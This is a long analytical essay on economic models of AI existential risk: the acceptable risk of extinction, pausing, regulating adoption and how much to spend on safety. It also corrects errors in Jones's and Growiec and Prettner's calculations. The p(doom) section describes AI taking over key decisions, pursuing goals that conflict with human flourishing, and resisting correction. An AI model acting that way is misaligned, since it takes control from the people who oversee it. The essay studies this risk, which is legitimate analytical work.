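Jones uses γ = 1.01 to represent logarithmic utility. With γ at exactly 1 or below, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100%, because any chance of infinite utility outweighs a finite amount. He finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. The blogger harsimony (2024), who extended the model in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the value measured from people's behaviour at about 1.5. At that value, the cutoff for 10% growth is about 10%, twice the cutoff at γ = 2.

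In talks in 2025, Jones gave the cutoff as "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. That matches the working paper's cutoff for γ = 3, but the paper's cutoff for γ = 2 is much higher, at 4.9%.

The economist Philip Trammell has raised a reasonable objection to the fixed ceiling, which Tom Houlden reports in *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* (2024), a forum post that summarises and extends the working paper. An infinitely rich person today can live better than an infinitely rich person 1,000 years ago, because today's medicines and electronics did not exist then. New products may therefore raise the ceiling, and inventing new products is much of what people hope AI will do. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to almost 19%. The caution of the γ = 2 results thus depends on the assumption that even unlimited AI invention could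 make a year of life at most one-sixth better than it is now.

### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that can raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. At 10% growth, this raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29.0% for γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3.

Nearly all of this comes from longer lives. For γ = 2, the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, so the constant stream of 7 is worth 467 instead of 350. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the cutoff would be 25.8%. Raising growth to 10% adds only about three percentage points.

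Jones explains this by saying that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk. Extra consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer, but an extra year of life adds a full year of utility, which is also what extinction takes away. This is clearest in the first model. With ordinary mortality included, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of extinction risk and ordinary mortality matters. If AI brings a yearly extinction risk of 0.5% and cuts other deaths from 1% to 0.5%, each person is exactly as likely to die as before, and the extra growth comes with no added risk of death. This reasoning assumes that a chance of everyone dying together is no worse than the same number of separate deaths, which many people would dispute.

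Discounting the future less makes society more careful if AI doesn't extend life, and less careful if it does. Without life extension, society is more careful because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% in this case, the extinction-risk cutoff for infinite consumption drops from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective discount rate does.

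If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises above 90%, even with γ = 3. The effective discount rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so a constant stream of utility is worth about 182 years of utility (1/0.0055) without AI and 2,000 years (1/0.0005) with it. A 90% chance of extinction reduces the 2,000 years to an expected 200, which is still more than 182.

The model holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year forever. After 500 years, there are 12 times as many people as there would otherwise have been. Most of the gain that justifies the 90% gamble goes to these additional people, so the 90% figure does not measure the risk that any particular person would accept for a longer life.

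Jones argues that the result doesn't depend on permanent population growth. In his example, the same number of people are born each year and live for a fixed time. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population once, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this. That risk is still very high but well below 90%, so population growth accounts for much of the higher figure.

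Houlden describes a version of the model with two discount rates, one that people apply to their own future years and one that society applies to future generations. If people discount their own lives at 1% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises the discounted value of a life by a third, and the cutoff is about 25%. Jones says in his 2025 talk that this cutoff holds even when the social discount rate falls to zero. About 25% is the better-supported cutoff because it doesn't require anyone to value an ever larger population.

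### Letting the population grow

If AI can double lifespans, it might also change the birth rate. Houlden adds population growth at a rate n to the first model, but only while AI runs. The stopping rule becomes v(c) = g/(δ − n). With a yearly extinction risk δ of 1% and population growth n of 0.5%, society should behave as if the risk were 0.5%. If n is at least δ, society should never stop AI, because on average AI adds people at least as fast as the extinction risk removes them. This follows from total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, so twice as many equally happy people are twice as good.

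Harsimony makes a similar change to the second model and finds that the acceptable risk rises in a straight line with population growth after AI. Fast enough growth would justify a risk above 100%, which makes no sense. To avoid this, harsimony tries making additional people count for less as the population gets larger. With population growth of 1% without AI and 2% with it, the variants give these cutoffs:

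| Model | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| Jones's original, with mortality halved | 30% |
| Population growth added | 52% |
| Welfare proportional to the logarithm of population | 36% |
| Additional people count for still less | 8% |

Harsimony collects published estimates of the probability of doom, finds a median of 25%, and asks whether most of these models therefore support going ahead with AI as it is.

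The 36% figure depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Harsimony sets today's population to 1 to simplify the algebra. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people alive today contribute nothing, and all the value comes from population growth. If one counts the actual 8 billion people, the logarithm is about 23, and doubling the population adds only 0.7. This almost eliminates the benefit of faster population growth, and with it most of the acceptable risk. The units matter because the model compares welfare with extinction, which it fixes at zero, and not just one level of welfare with another.

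The 52% figure doesn't rely on such a trick, but it does assume total utilitarianism, so a government that cares only about its existing citizens has no reason to accept it.

Harsimony also considers a society that uses the same cutoff several times, though the cutoffs are for a single decision. A society that took a 29% risk of extinction at each of five turning points would have an 18% chance of surviving them all.

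### What Jones leaves out

In the article that SIEPR republished, Jones warns that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. In the working paper, he says he wants to show how the answer changes with the assumptions, and he sets aside the question of how anyone would shut AI down. He lists three omissions. Spending on AI safety could lower the risk. It might be best to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can before applying a calculation like his. And many people think a 10% chance of human extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, a view that would lower the cutoffs.

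The first two omissions limit what one can infer from a cutoff. If the risk is below the cutoff, using AI now is better than never using it, but waiting ten years might be better still, because AI might be safer by then.

Houlden adds some missing features to the first model, beginning with 2% growth whenever AI is off and risk spread over the years in which AI runs. With near-logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15, which reduces the total risk of extinction from 31% to 14%. With γ of 2 or 3, society should no longer use AI at all. AI is less worthwhile in this version because it adds only eight points of growth a year instead of ten, and because extinction also destroys the richer lives people would have had without AI. Ordinary growth matters much less if AI brings 30% growth.

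Jones also considers a six-month pause before society uses an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause delays the growth, but he assumes that safety research during it reduces the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In his results, the pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. Its effect on the discounted value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%.

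Houlden then lets society choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a 5-year pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. He originally concluded that any pause required fast safety progress and either a low γ or a low discount rate, and that a γ of 2 or 3 ruled out a pause even at very low discount rates.

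In August 2025 he added a correction: his code had found a local optimum instead of the global one. With the new code, pausing is optimal in cases where the old code had found no pause. He left the original table in the post, so anyone who cites it as evidence against pausing is relying on incorrect results.

A pause can be worthwhile even when γ is 2, as one can check by hand. Suppose the discount rate is 2%, AI brings 30% growth, and the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% for each year of waiting. In the same units of discounted utility as before, never using AI is worth 325. Using it immediately for about two and a half years, the optimal length, is worth 328.9. Waiting 14 years and then using it for about six is worth 332.0, and also lowers the total extinction risk from about 2.5% to 1.5%. On these assumptions, even a six-month pause that reduces the risk by 5% does slightly better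 than no pause, so Houlden's results for short pauses may need correcting as well.

All of these gains come from the assumed rate of safety progress, for which Houlden has no evidence. He acknowledges that pausing alone is unlikely to make AI safer and that people would have to invest in safety research during the pause.

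## Models in which danger changes with growth, delay and damage

In Jones's models, all the danger comes from AI, so a society that never uses it is safe. The yearly risk is also fixed, regardless of wealth or experience. Other economists have dropped these assumptions and asked how fast society should proceed. Their answers range from getting through the dangerous period quickly to almost never taking the risk.

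### Hurrying through a time of perils

A state risk is a danger that adds up for as long as a situation lasts. Nuclear weapons, for example, would still be dangerous if all research stopped tomorrow. A transition risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as by switching on an untested technology. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with state risk alone. Each level of technology, A, carries a yearly probability δ(A) of existential catastrophe, and technology keeps improving. The risks of all future years add up to a total, X, and humanity's chance of surviving them is e^(−X). The faster technology improves, the less time people spend at each level:

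X = ∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA

where s(A) is the speed of progress at level A. If X is finite, speeding up lowers it and raises the chance of survival, even if the yearly risk rises at first. If X is infinite, because advanced technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain and a temporary burst of progress can't prevent it. Stopping for good is fatal in this model, because any fixed yearly risk will eventually be realised. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 63% over 1,000 years.

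So far, this gives people a reason to hurry only if safety lies ahead. The second half of the paper gives a reason to expect that it does. Society could consume everything its technology allows, but chooses to consume only a fraction x and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how fast technology adds danger and β how well sacrifice reduces it. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, so x stays at 1 and the risk grows with technology. Once they are rich enough, they start giving up consumption and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economists' idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries get richer. In an early draft that he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may now be in a "time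 of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is above 1, the yearly risk eventually shrinks at a rate of

g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology, and long-run survival is possible. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, more consumption always remains worth some danger, and catastrophe is certain in the end. When γ is below 1, faster growth can even bring it forward. Survival also requires β to be larger than α. Otherwise, people can keep the risk from rising only by consuming less and less.

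Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5, growth and discount rates of 2%, α = 1, β = 2 and a yearly risk of 0.1% today. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. In the very long run, these values imply that the risk falls by 0.4% a year and consumption grows by only 0.8% a year, because a growing share of potential consumption goes to safety. A sudden jump of ten years' progress raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points.

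This small gain implies that each year of general delay worsens the odds by about 0.07 points. A pause therefore improves the odds if each year of it reduces AI risk by more than that, even with this much background danger.

### When faster progress adds to the danger

The result applies to a speed-up of everything that affects risk, including protective measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed timetable and the yearly risk after t years is A/(1+t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1+t, the total risk X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1+t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. AI would resemble the second case if its capabilities improved much faster while laws and safety research developed at the same pace as before.

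For the same reason, the paper doesn't argue against slowing AI in particular. It points out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything at once. It also says it isn't arguing against regulating risky technologies, and in its model growth makes people safer through regulation.

Transition risk also changes the result. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ = 1, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner interpret Jones's models, each step carries the same risk however quickly people take it, so speed doesn't affect the total risk. If ζ is above 1, running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, so faster progress raises the total risk.

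If society also responds with the best safety policy, the threshold rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. Faster progress then lowers the total risk unless the danger rises extremely steeply with speed. This result assumes that one safety measure can cover any number of experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for equipment that every laboratory needs.

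In a new version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine the two kinds of risk and conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage explaining that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The commentary argues that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun", and concludes that slowing down is usually a mistake.

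That is a much stronger claim, because a rate can be positive and still far below today's. Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year and the transition risk rises with the square of the pace. If the transition risk at today's pace is also 0.1% a year, today's pace is the safest. If it is 2.5% a year, the safest pace is a fifth of today's. People who think advanced AI is by far the greatest danger are in effect assuming the second figure.

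*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues for delay along these lines. It estimates that delaying superintelligent AI by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1% and raise the risk from natural disasters by 0.0001%. Nuclear war adds little risk, at about 1 in 1,000 per century. The comparison leaves out engineered pandemics, but Ord's estimate of 3% per century for those is about 0.03% a year. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether a year of delay lowers AI risk by about 1%, which is much harder to establish than the background risks.

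Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism also depends on good policy. Carl Shulman, co-author of the prevention programme discussed earlier, objected to Aschenbrenner's early version mainly because it treats safety policy as one collective decision by all of humanity, whereas rival states and companies each decide for themselves. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes his objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their result, but think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. There is some evidence that societies turn towards safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy. But the side effects of fossil fuels built up visibly over decades, and an AI catastrophe may give much less warning.

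The philosopher David Thorstad had a different objection, according to a forum post titled *Summary*. In the 2020 version, danger comes from consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. The 2024 version makes the risk depend directly on technology, which its authors believe answers him. It does answer his objection about where danger comes from, but the model still assumes that people can always buy more safety by consuming less, and nobody knows whether that is true of superintelligent AI.

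### Adopting slowly in order to learn

Waiting looks better if the existing technology is safe and people can learn over time whether the new one is too. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this case in an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy or AI-aided cyberattacks. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of them can't switch back.

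Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come. Write μ for the probability that one is coming and λ for the yearly rate at which it would then arrive. Each year without a disaster is good news, and μ falls according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. When all sectors are equally productive with the new technology, a sector should switch once

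Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. D is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the yearly chance of disaster times the chance of getting stuck times the loss from being stuck. That loss is the old technology's future output plus all future damage beyond what the new technology produces.

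A faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. Damage is proportional to the technology's power, so both grow at the rate g_N. At a 4% discount rate, permanent damage has a present value of 71 times the first year's damage if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth therefore makes getting stuck with the damage about seven times as bad. It also reduces the loss from a short delay, because most of the benefits lie far in the future and the delay hardly affects them.

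Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and an even chance that a sector gets stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and both technologies start out equally good. Applying their rule year by year gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched, provided no disaster has happened:

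| Years | Remaining chance of disaster | Adoption, 2.6% growth | Adoption, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology starts spreading sooner because it overtakes the old one sooner, but after about 22 years its adoption falls behind that of the slower technology. Full adoption takes about 43 years for the slower technology and 59 for the faster one.

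These figures come from a narrow range of growth rates. The model requires g_N to be below the discount rate, and adoption falls to zero as the two rates meet. At 3.8% growth and a 4% discount rate, the two are nearly equal. Jones's 10% growth doesn't fit the model unless the discount rate is above 10%. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however rich they get, and they acknowledge that changing this assumption could have a large effect.

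The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the new technology's output (D below 1). Faster growth then favours faster adoption, because even a stuck sector is better off with the new technology in the long run. The result therefore depends on how one counts extinction. If extinction counts only as lost output, D is 1, the term containing g_N disappears from the rule, and faster growth again favours adoption. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's work, D is about 6 and the case for slow adoption returns.

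A more serious weakness is the assumption that the estimated chance of disaster falls with time, whether or not anyone is using the technology. In the slower-growth case, no sector should switch for about 18 years, during which the estimate falls from 20% to 9% even though no one has used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for disinformation, but decades without superintelligent AI would reveal little about whether it is safe. If people can learn only from use, it may be best to experiment early in a few sectors, a possibility Acemoglu and Lensman leave to future work. They also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

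Private firms switch too early in this model because they receive all the extra output but bear only part of the damage. In one example, a firm's loss is the square root of the damage to society, so it treats a loss of four as two. Full adoption then takes about 30 years instead of 43 for the slower technology, and 40 instead of 59 for the faster one. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. For example, disinformation may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to adopt the technology.

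A tax on each sector's use of the technology, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, would correct both problems, but regulators may not know enough to set it. A single tax for all sectors slows adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has a safe record, and prove that some rule of this kind always does better than leaving firms alone.

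Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, studies a similar problem with two competing lines of research, but finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios. Liability can't work after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue or to pay damages.

### A tree of scenarios for transformative AI

Both of these models treat technology as something that people control and can regulate. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what happens if people lose that control. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and they break the chance of disaster into four steps:

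- p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives within a given period.
- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the probability that its goals are good at first but it can't be corrected when they go wrong later.

Multiplying along the branches of the tree gives

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

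If all four are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. Growiec and Prettner construct several such combinations to match well-known people's public estimates, but they warn that they invented the individual numbers themselves.

Two gambles with a similar p(doom) can differ greatly in their chance of a good outcome. In this model, economic growth explodes only if AI takes over, because human decisions would otherwise slow it down. With all four probabilities at 50%, the chance of a takeover that goes well is only 6%. If transformative AI is certain to come, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of each kind of failure, p(doom) is not much lower, at 15%, but the gamble is far better because the chance of a good takeover is 65%.

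To decide how much risk is acceptable, Growiec and Prettner compare growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover to growth of 30% a year after one. In their preferred case, with γ = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, society should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. (The figure of 0.0028% in one passage of the paper is a misprint.) If extinction is certain but comes later, they find the gamble worthwhile only if people have at least 196 years first. The two results are nearly the same because, at a 3% discount rate, the years after the 196th make up about 0.28% of the future's total value.

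They also consider a danger that grows with consumption, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but under an AI whose fixed goals prevent spending on safety. Greater wealth then doesn't make people safer, because no one who values safety decides how to spend it. For γ = 1.5, society should therefore never take the gamble unless the link between consumption and danger is vanishingly weak.

The 0.28% cutoff is far stricter than Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, a choice the paper hardly discusses. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which puts subsistence at about $1 a year if consumption is around $50,000 a year. This makes life today extremely good compared with death and leaves almost nothing for AI to improve. The table shows the value of a year of life, v(c), under this choice,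 and how much the acceptable risk changes if v(c) is 6, as in Jones's work, and everything else stays the same.

| γ | v(c) implied by the paper | Acceptable risk in the paper | Acceptable risk if v(c) = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

No evidence on the value of a statistical life supports a v(c) of 430, let alone 47,000. The paper's conclusion that AI must be "almost" completely safe when γ is above 1 therefore depends on an implausibly high value of life. With a realistic value, risks within the range of the expert estimates are acceptable in the same model, even without counting any gain from longer lives, which raised Jones's cutoffs above 25%.

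### Paying to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner also ask what society would pay for safety if nobody can stop AI. They compare a risky takeover with a safe one in which people permanently give up a fixed share of their consumption. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, people would give up as much as 87.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

This figure is for logarithmic utility, γ = 1. In the units of that formula, the average discounted utility of a year after a safe takeover is about 20.8, of which 10.8 comes from today's consumption and 10 from future growth. A 10% chance of losing everything lowers that average by 2.08. Giving up a share w of consumption every year lowers it by −log(1 − w), which equals 2.08 when w is 87.5%.

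The paper describes the willingness to pay for removing a 10% risk as 70% of yearly consumption or more. It calculates this only for γ = 1, with growth between 5% and 40% and discount rates between 0.2% and 5%. The lowest figure is 69%, at 5% growth and a 5% discount rate. For higher values of γ, the paper says that society would either not build the AI or would pay almost everything, but it doesn't give the amounts.

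Unlike the acceptable risk, the willingness to pay doesn't depend much on the paper's unusual value of life. If v(c) is 6, the payment in the main example falls from 87.5% to 80% for γ = 1, and is about 91% for γ = 1.5 and 88% for γ = 2. The bottom of the range for γ = 1 falls more, from 69% to 50%.

These payments are large mainly because people would make most of them from wealth they don't yet have. If consumption grows by 30% a year, someone who gives up 87.5% of it is back at today's level in about seven years and far above it soon after. People would give up a smaller share if AI weren't about to make them rich. With no growth, γ = 1 and v(c) = 6, they would pay 45% to remove the same risk.

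Growiec and Prettner make another claim that their calculations don't support. They write that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year even if p(doom) is below 0.01%, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. But their calculation assumes that AI has already taken over and has a 1% chance of each kind of failure, for a total risk of about 2%. The risk is only as low as 0.01% if a takeover is itself very unlikely, with a chance of 1 in 200 in their own illustration. Including that chance in the calculation reduces the payment to a small fraction of 1%.

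They conclude that current underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", citing an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. That was certainly tiny compared with what people would pay to remove a risk of even 1%. But nobody can currently buy complete removal of the risk, and the model leaves out how much each additional dollar of research reduces it. Willingness to pay for complete removal is therefore only an upper limit on what is worth spending.

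## Jones's estimate of what to spend on AI safety, tested against asteroid defence

Charles Jones's 2025 paper on spending against AI risk takes into account how much risk an extra dollar removes. Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI in any case, and asks how much of their income they should give up to make it less likely to kill them. The numbers below come from his working paper of March 2025, which places the danger in the next decade. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the published book chapter, places it in "the next decade or two". Both abstracts reach the same main conclusion, that in most cases spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if future generations count for nothing.

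### The Covid comparison

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. People stayed at home, businesses closed, and the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. In a 2020 study, Jones and two co-authors calculated that Americans would be willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would kill 0.44% of them.

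Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and he says he doesn't want to dwell on the comparison. It suggests a much lower value of life than the $10 million he goes on to use, which is about 118 years of GDP per head. If the shutdowns prevented as many deaths as the virus caused, Americans gave up 4% of a year's GDP to remove a 0.3% risk of death, which values a life at about 13 years of GDP per head. The pandemic is good evidence that a country will make large sacrifices in an emergency, but it doesn't support the higher value. People also knew how to avoid the virus, whereas nobody is sure how to make superintelligent AI safe.

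Jones also starts from a VSL of $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000. Spread over the 10 or 20 years in which the danger might arrive, that amounts to spending 5% to 10% of income a year to remove the whole risk.

### From willingness to pay to a budget

In the model, each person has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. After T years there is a single chance δ(x) that everyone dies, and spending lowers it. People choose x to maximise

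u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where V is the utility of the rest of their lives if they survive and β discounts it to the present. An extra dollar spent on safety costs u′(c) in lost consumption. It gains βV multiplied by the fall in risk. At the best level of spending the cost and the gain are equal, which Jones rearranges as

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c)

Here s is the share of income spent on safety. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last factor is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. For a rough answer, Jones assumes an effectiveness of at least 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The product is 1.8%, so society should spend close to 1.8% of GDP.

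A more exact answer requires a formula for how the risk falls as spending rises. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α using ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
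|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes, ξ | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives, T | 10 | 5–20 |
| Curvature of utility, γ | 2 | fixed |
| Discount rate | 1% a year | fixed |

With the baseline inputs, the best share s solves

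e^(6.93s) = 4.23(1 − s)²

The 6.93 is 10 × log 2, because spending continues for ten years and each full year of GDP spent would halve the removable risk. The 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5% × 122, where 0.5% is the removable risk and 122 is the value, in years of consumption, of the life that people would lose. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live values them at 180 years of consumption. After ten years, the remaining 30 are worth 135, which discounting at 1% a year lowers to 122. The factor (1 − s)² appears because γ = 2, which means that giving up a dollar reduces welfare more when consumption is lower.

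As s rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks. They meet at s = 15.8%, where both are about 3. Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

### Ten years of costs counted as one

That answer fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Someone who consumes $56,000 a year and gives up 15.8% of it for ten years pays about $88,000 to reduce their chance of dying by 0.33 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $33,000. At the reduced value Jones uses (122 years of consumption, or $6.8 million), it is worth $23,000, so the cost is nearly four times the benefit. The cost also exceeds the benefit in Jones's own figures. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158%.

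The error is one of units. A period in the model lasts ten years, so giving up a share s of consumption costs ten years' worth of that share. Jones's equation counts the effect of ten years of spending on the risk but charges people for only one year of it. Charging for all ten divides the right side by ten:

e^(6.93s) = 0.423(1 − s)²

At s = 0, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.423. The first dollar therefore buys 42 cents' worth of safety and each later dollar buys less, so the best amount to spend with the baseline inputs is zero. The rough estimate of 1.8% has the same problem, and it falls to 0.18% if the spending lasts ten years. Jones used the same approximation in slides from August 2025.

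The next table gives Jones's results when he changes one input at a time. The last column shows the results recalculated to include every year's costs. Spending is worthwhile only where the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety.

| Change from the baseline | Jones's best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk | Benefit of the first dollar, all years charged |
|---|---|---|---|
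| None | 15.8 | 0.67% | $0.42 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% | $0.21 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% | $0.85 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% | $0.17 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% | $0.68 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% | $0.14 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% | $0.98 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% | $0.21 |
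| VSL of $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% | $0.63 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% | $0.52 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% | $0.26 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% | $1.55 |

Only the last case passes. It adds a future generation as large as today's population and values each of those lives twice as much as a current one, because they have not yet begun. Optimal spending is then about 5% of GDP a year. The only case that passes therefore depends on valuing future people, whereas Jones's central claim is that selfish people have reason enough to spend heavily.

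The claim can still hold if the risk is higher. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk exceeds 2.4%, and at 5%, the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the corrected equation gives spending of 8.3% of GDP a year.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range, with every value in the range equally likely.

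| | Baseline ranges | One future generation counts | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending (% of GDP) | 8.1 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Runs in which zero is best | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which at least 1% of GDP is best | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The claim that most scenarios justify spending 1% of GDP is based on the 65.1% figure. That figure isn't the probability that such spending is worthwhile, because Jones chose the ranges. The simulations also use the equation that counts only one year's spending as a cost. When every year's spending is counted, with the same baseline ranges, any spending is worthwhile in only about 15% of cases.

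Jones states a simple condition for spending nothing. Write W for what it is worth to remove all the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP. Zero is best when

ξ × T × W < 1

In the baseline this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold of 1. It would fall below 1 if the risk were 0.1% or if money could remove only a tenth of the risk. But including T, the factor of 10, is part of the same mistake. Without it the product is 0.3, and the condition naturally means that spending a year's GDP on safety has to buy more than a year's GDP worth of safety.

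### What a dollar of safety work achieves

The result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones had no measurements of this, so he assumed the figures. So none of this proves that the world spends too much on AI safety, or even that 1% of GDP would be too much.

Jones's baseline assumes that small budgets achieve very little. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so on his curve the first $10 billion lowers the risk by roughly one in a million, from 1% to 0.9999%. The AI measures in Shulman and Thornley's programme need about 14 times that effect to break even. A small research field usually has cheap opportunities left, so its first $10 billion may well do much better than his curve implies. But the curve has only one effectiveness parameter, so assuming a modest effect from spending a whole year's GDP, which nobody proposes, also means assuming a tiny effect from the first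 few billion.

Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety for ten years would cost the United States about $3 trillion. At Jones's value of life, the spending would pay for itself if it removed a twelfth of a 1% risk, or an eighth if one counts the cost against GDP per head of $85,000 instead of consumption of $56,000. It is not absurd to hope for a reduction of that size, but whether it is realistic depends on what researchers could do with the money, and the value of a statistical life has no bearing on that.

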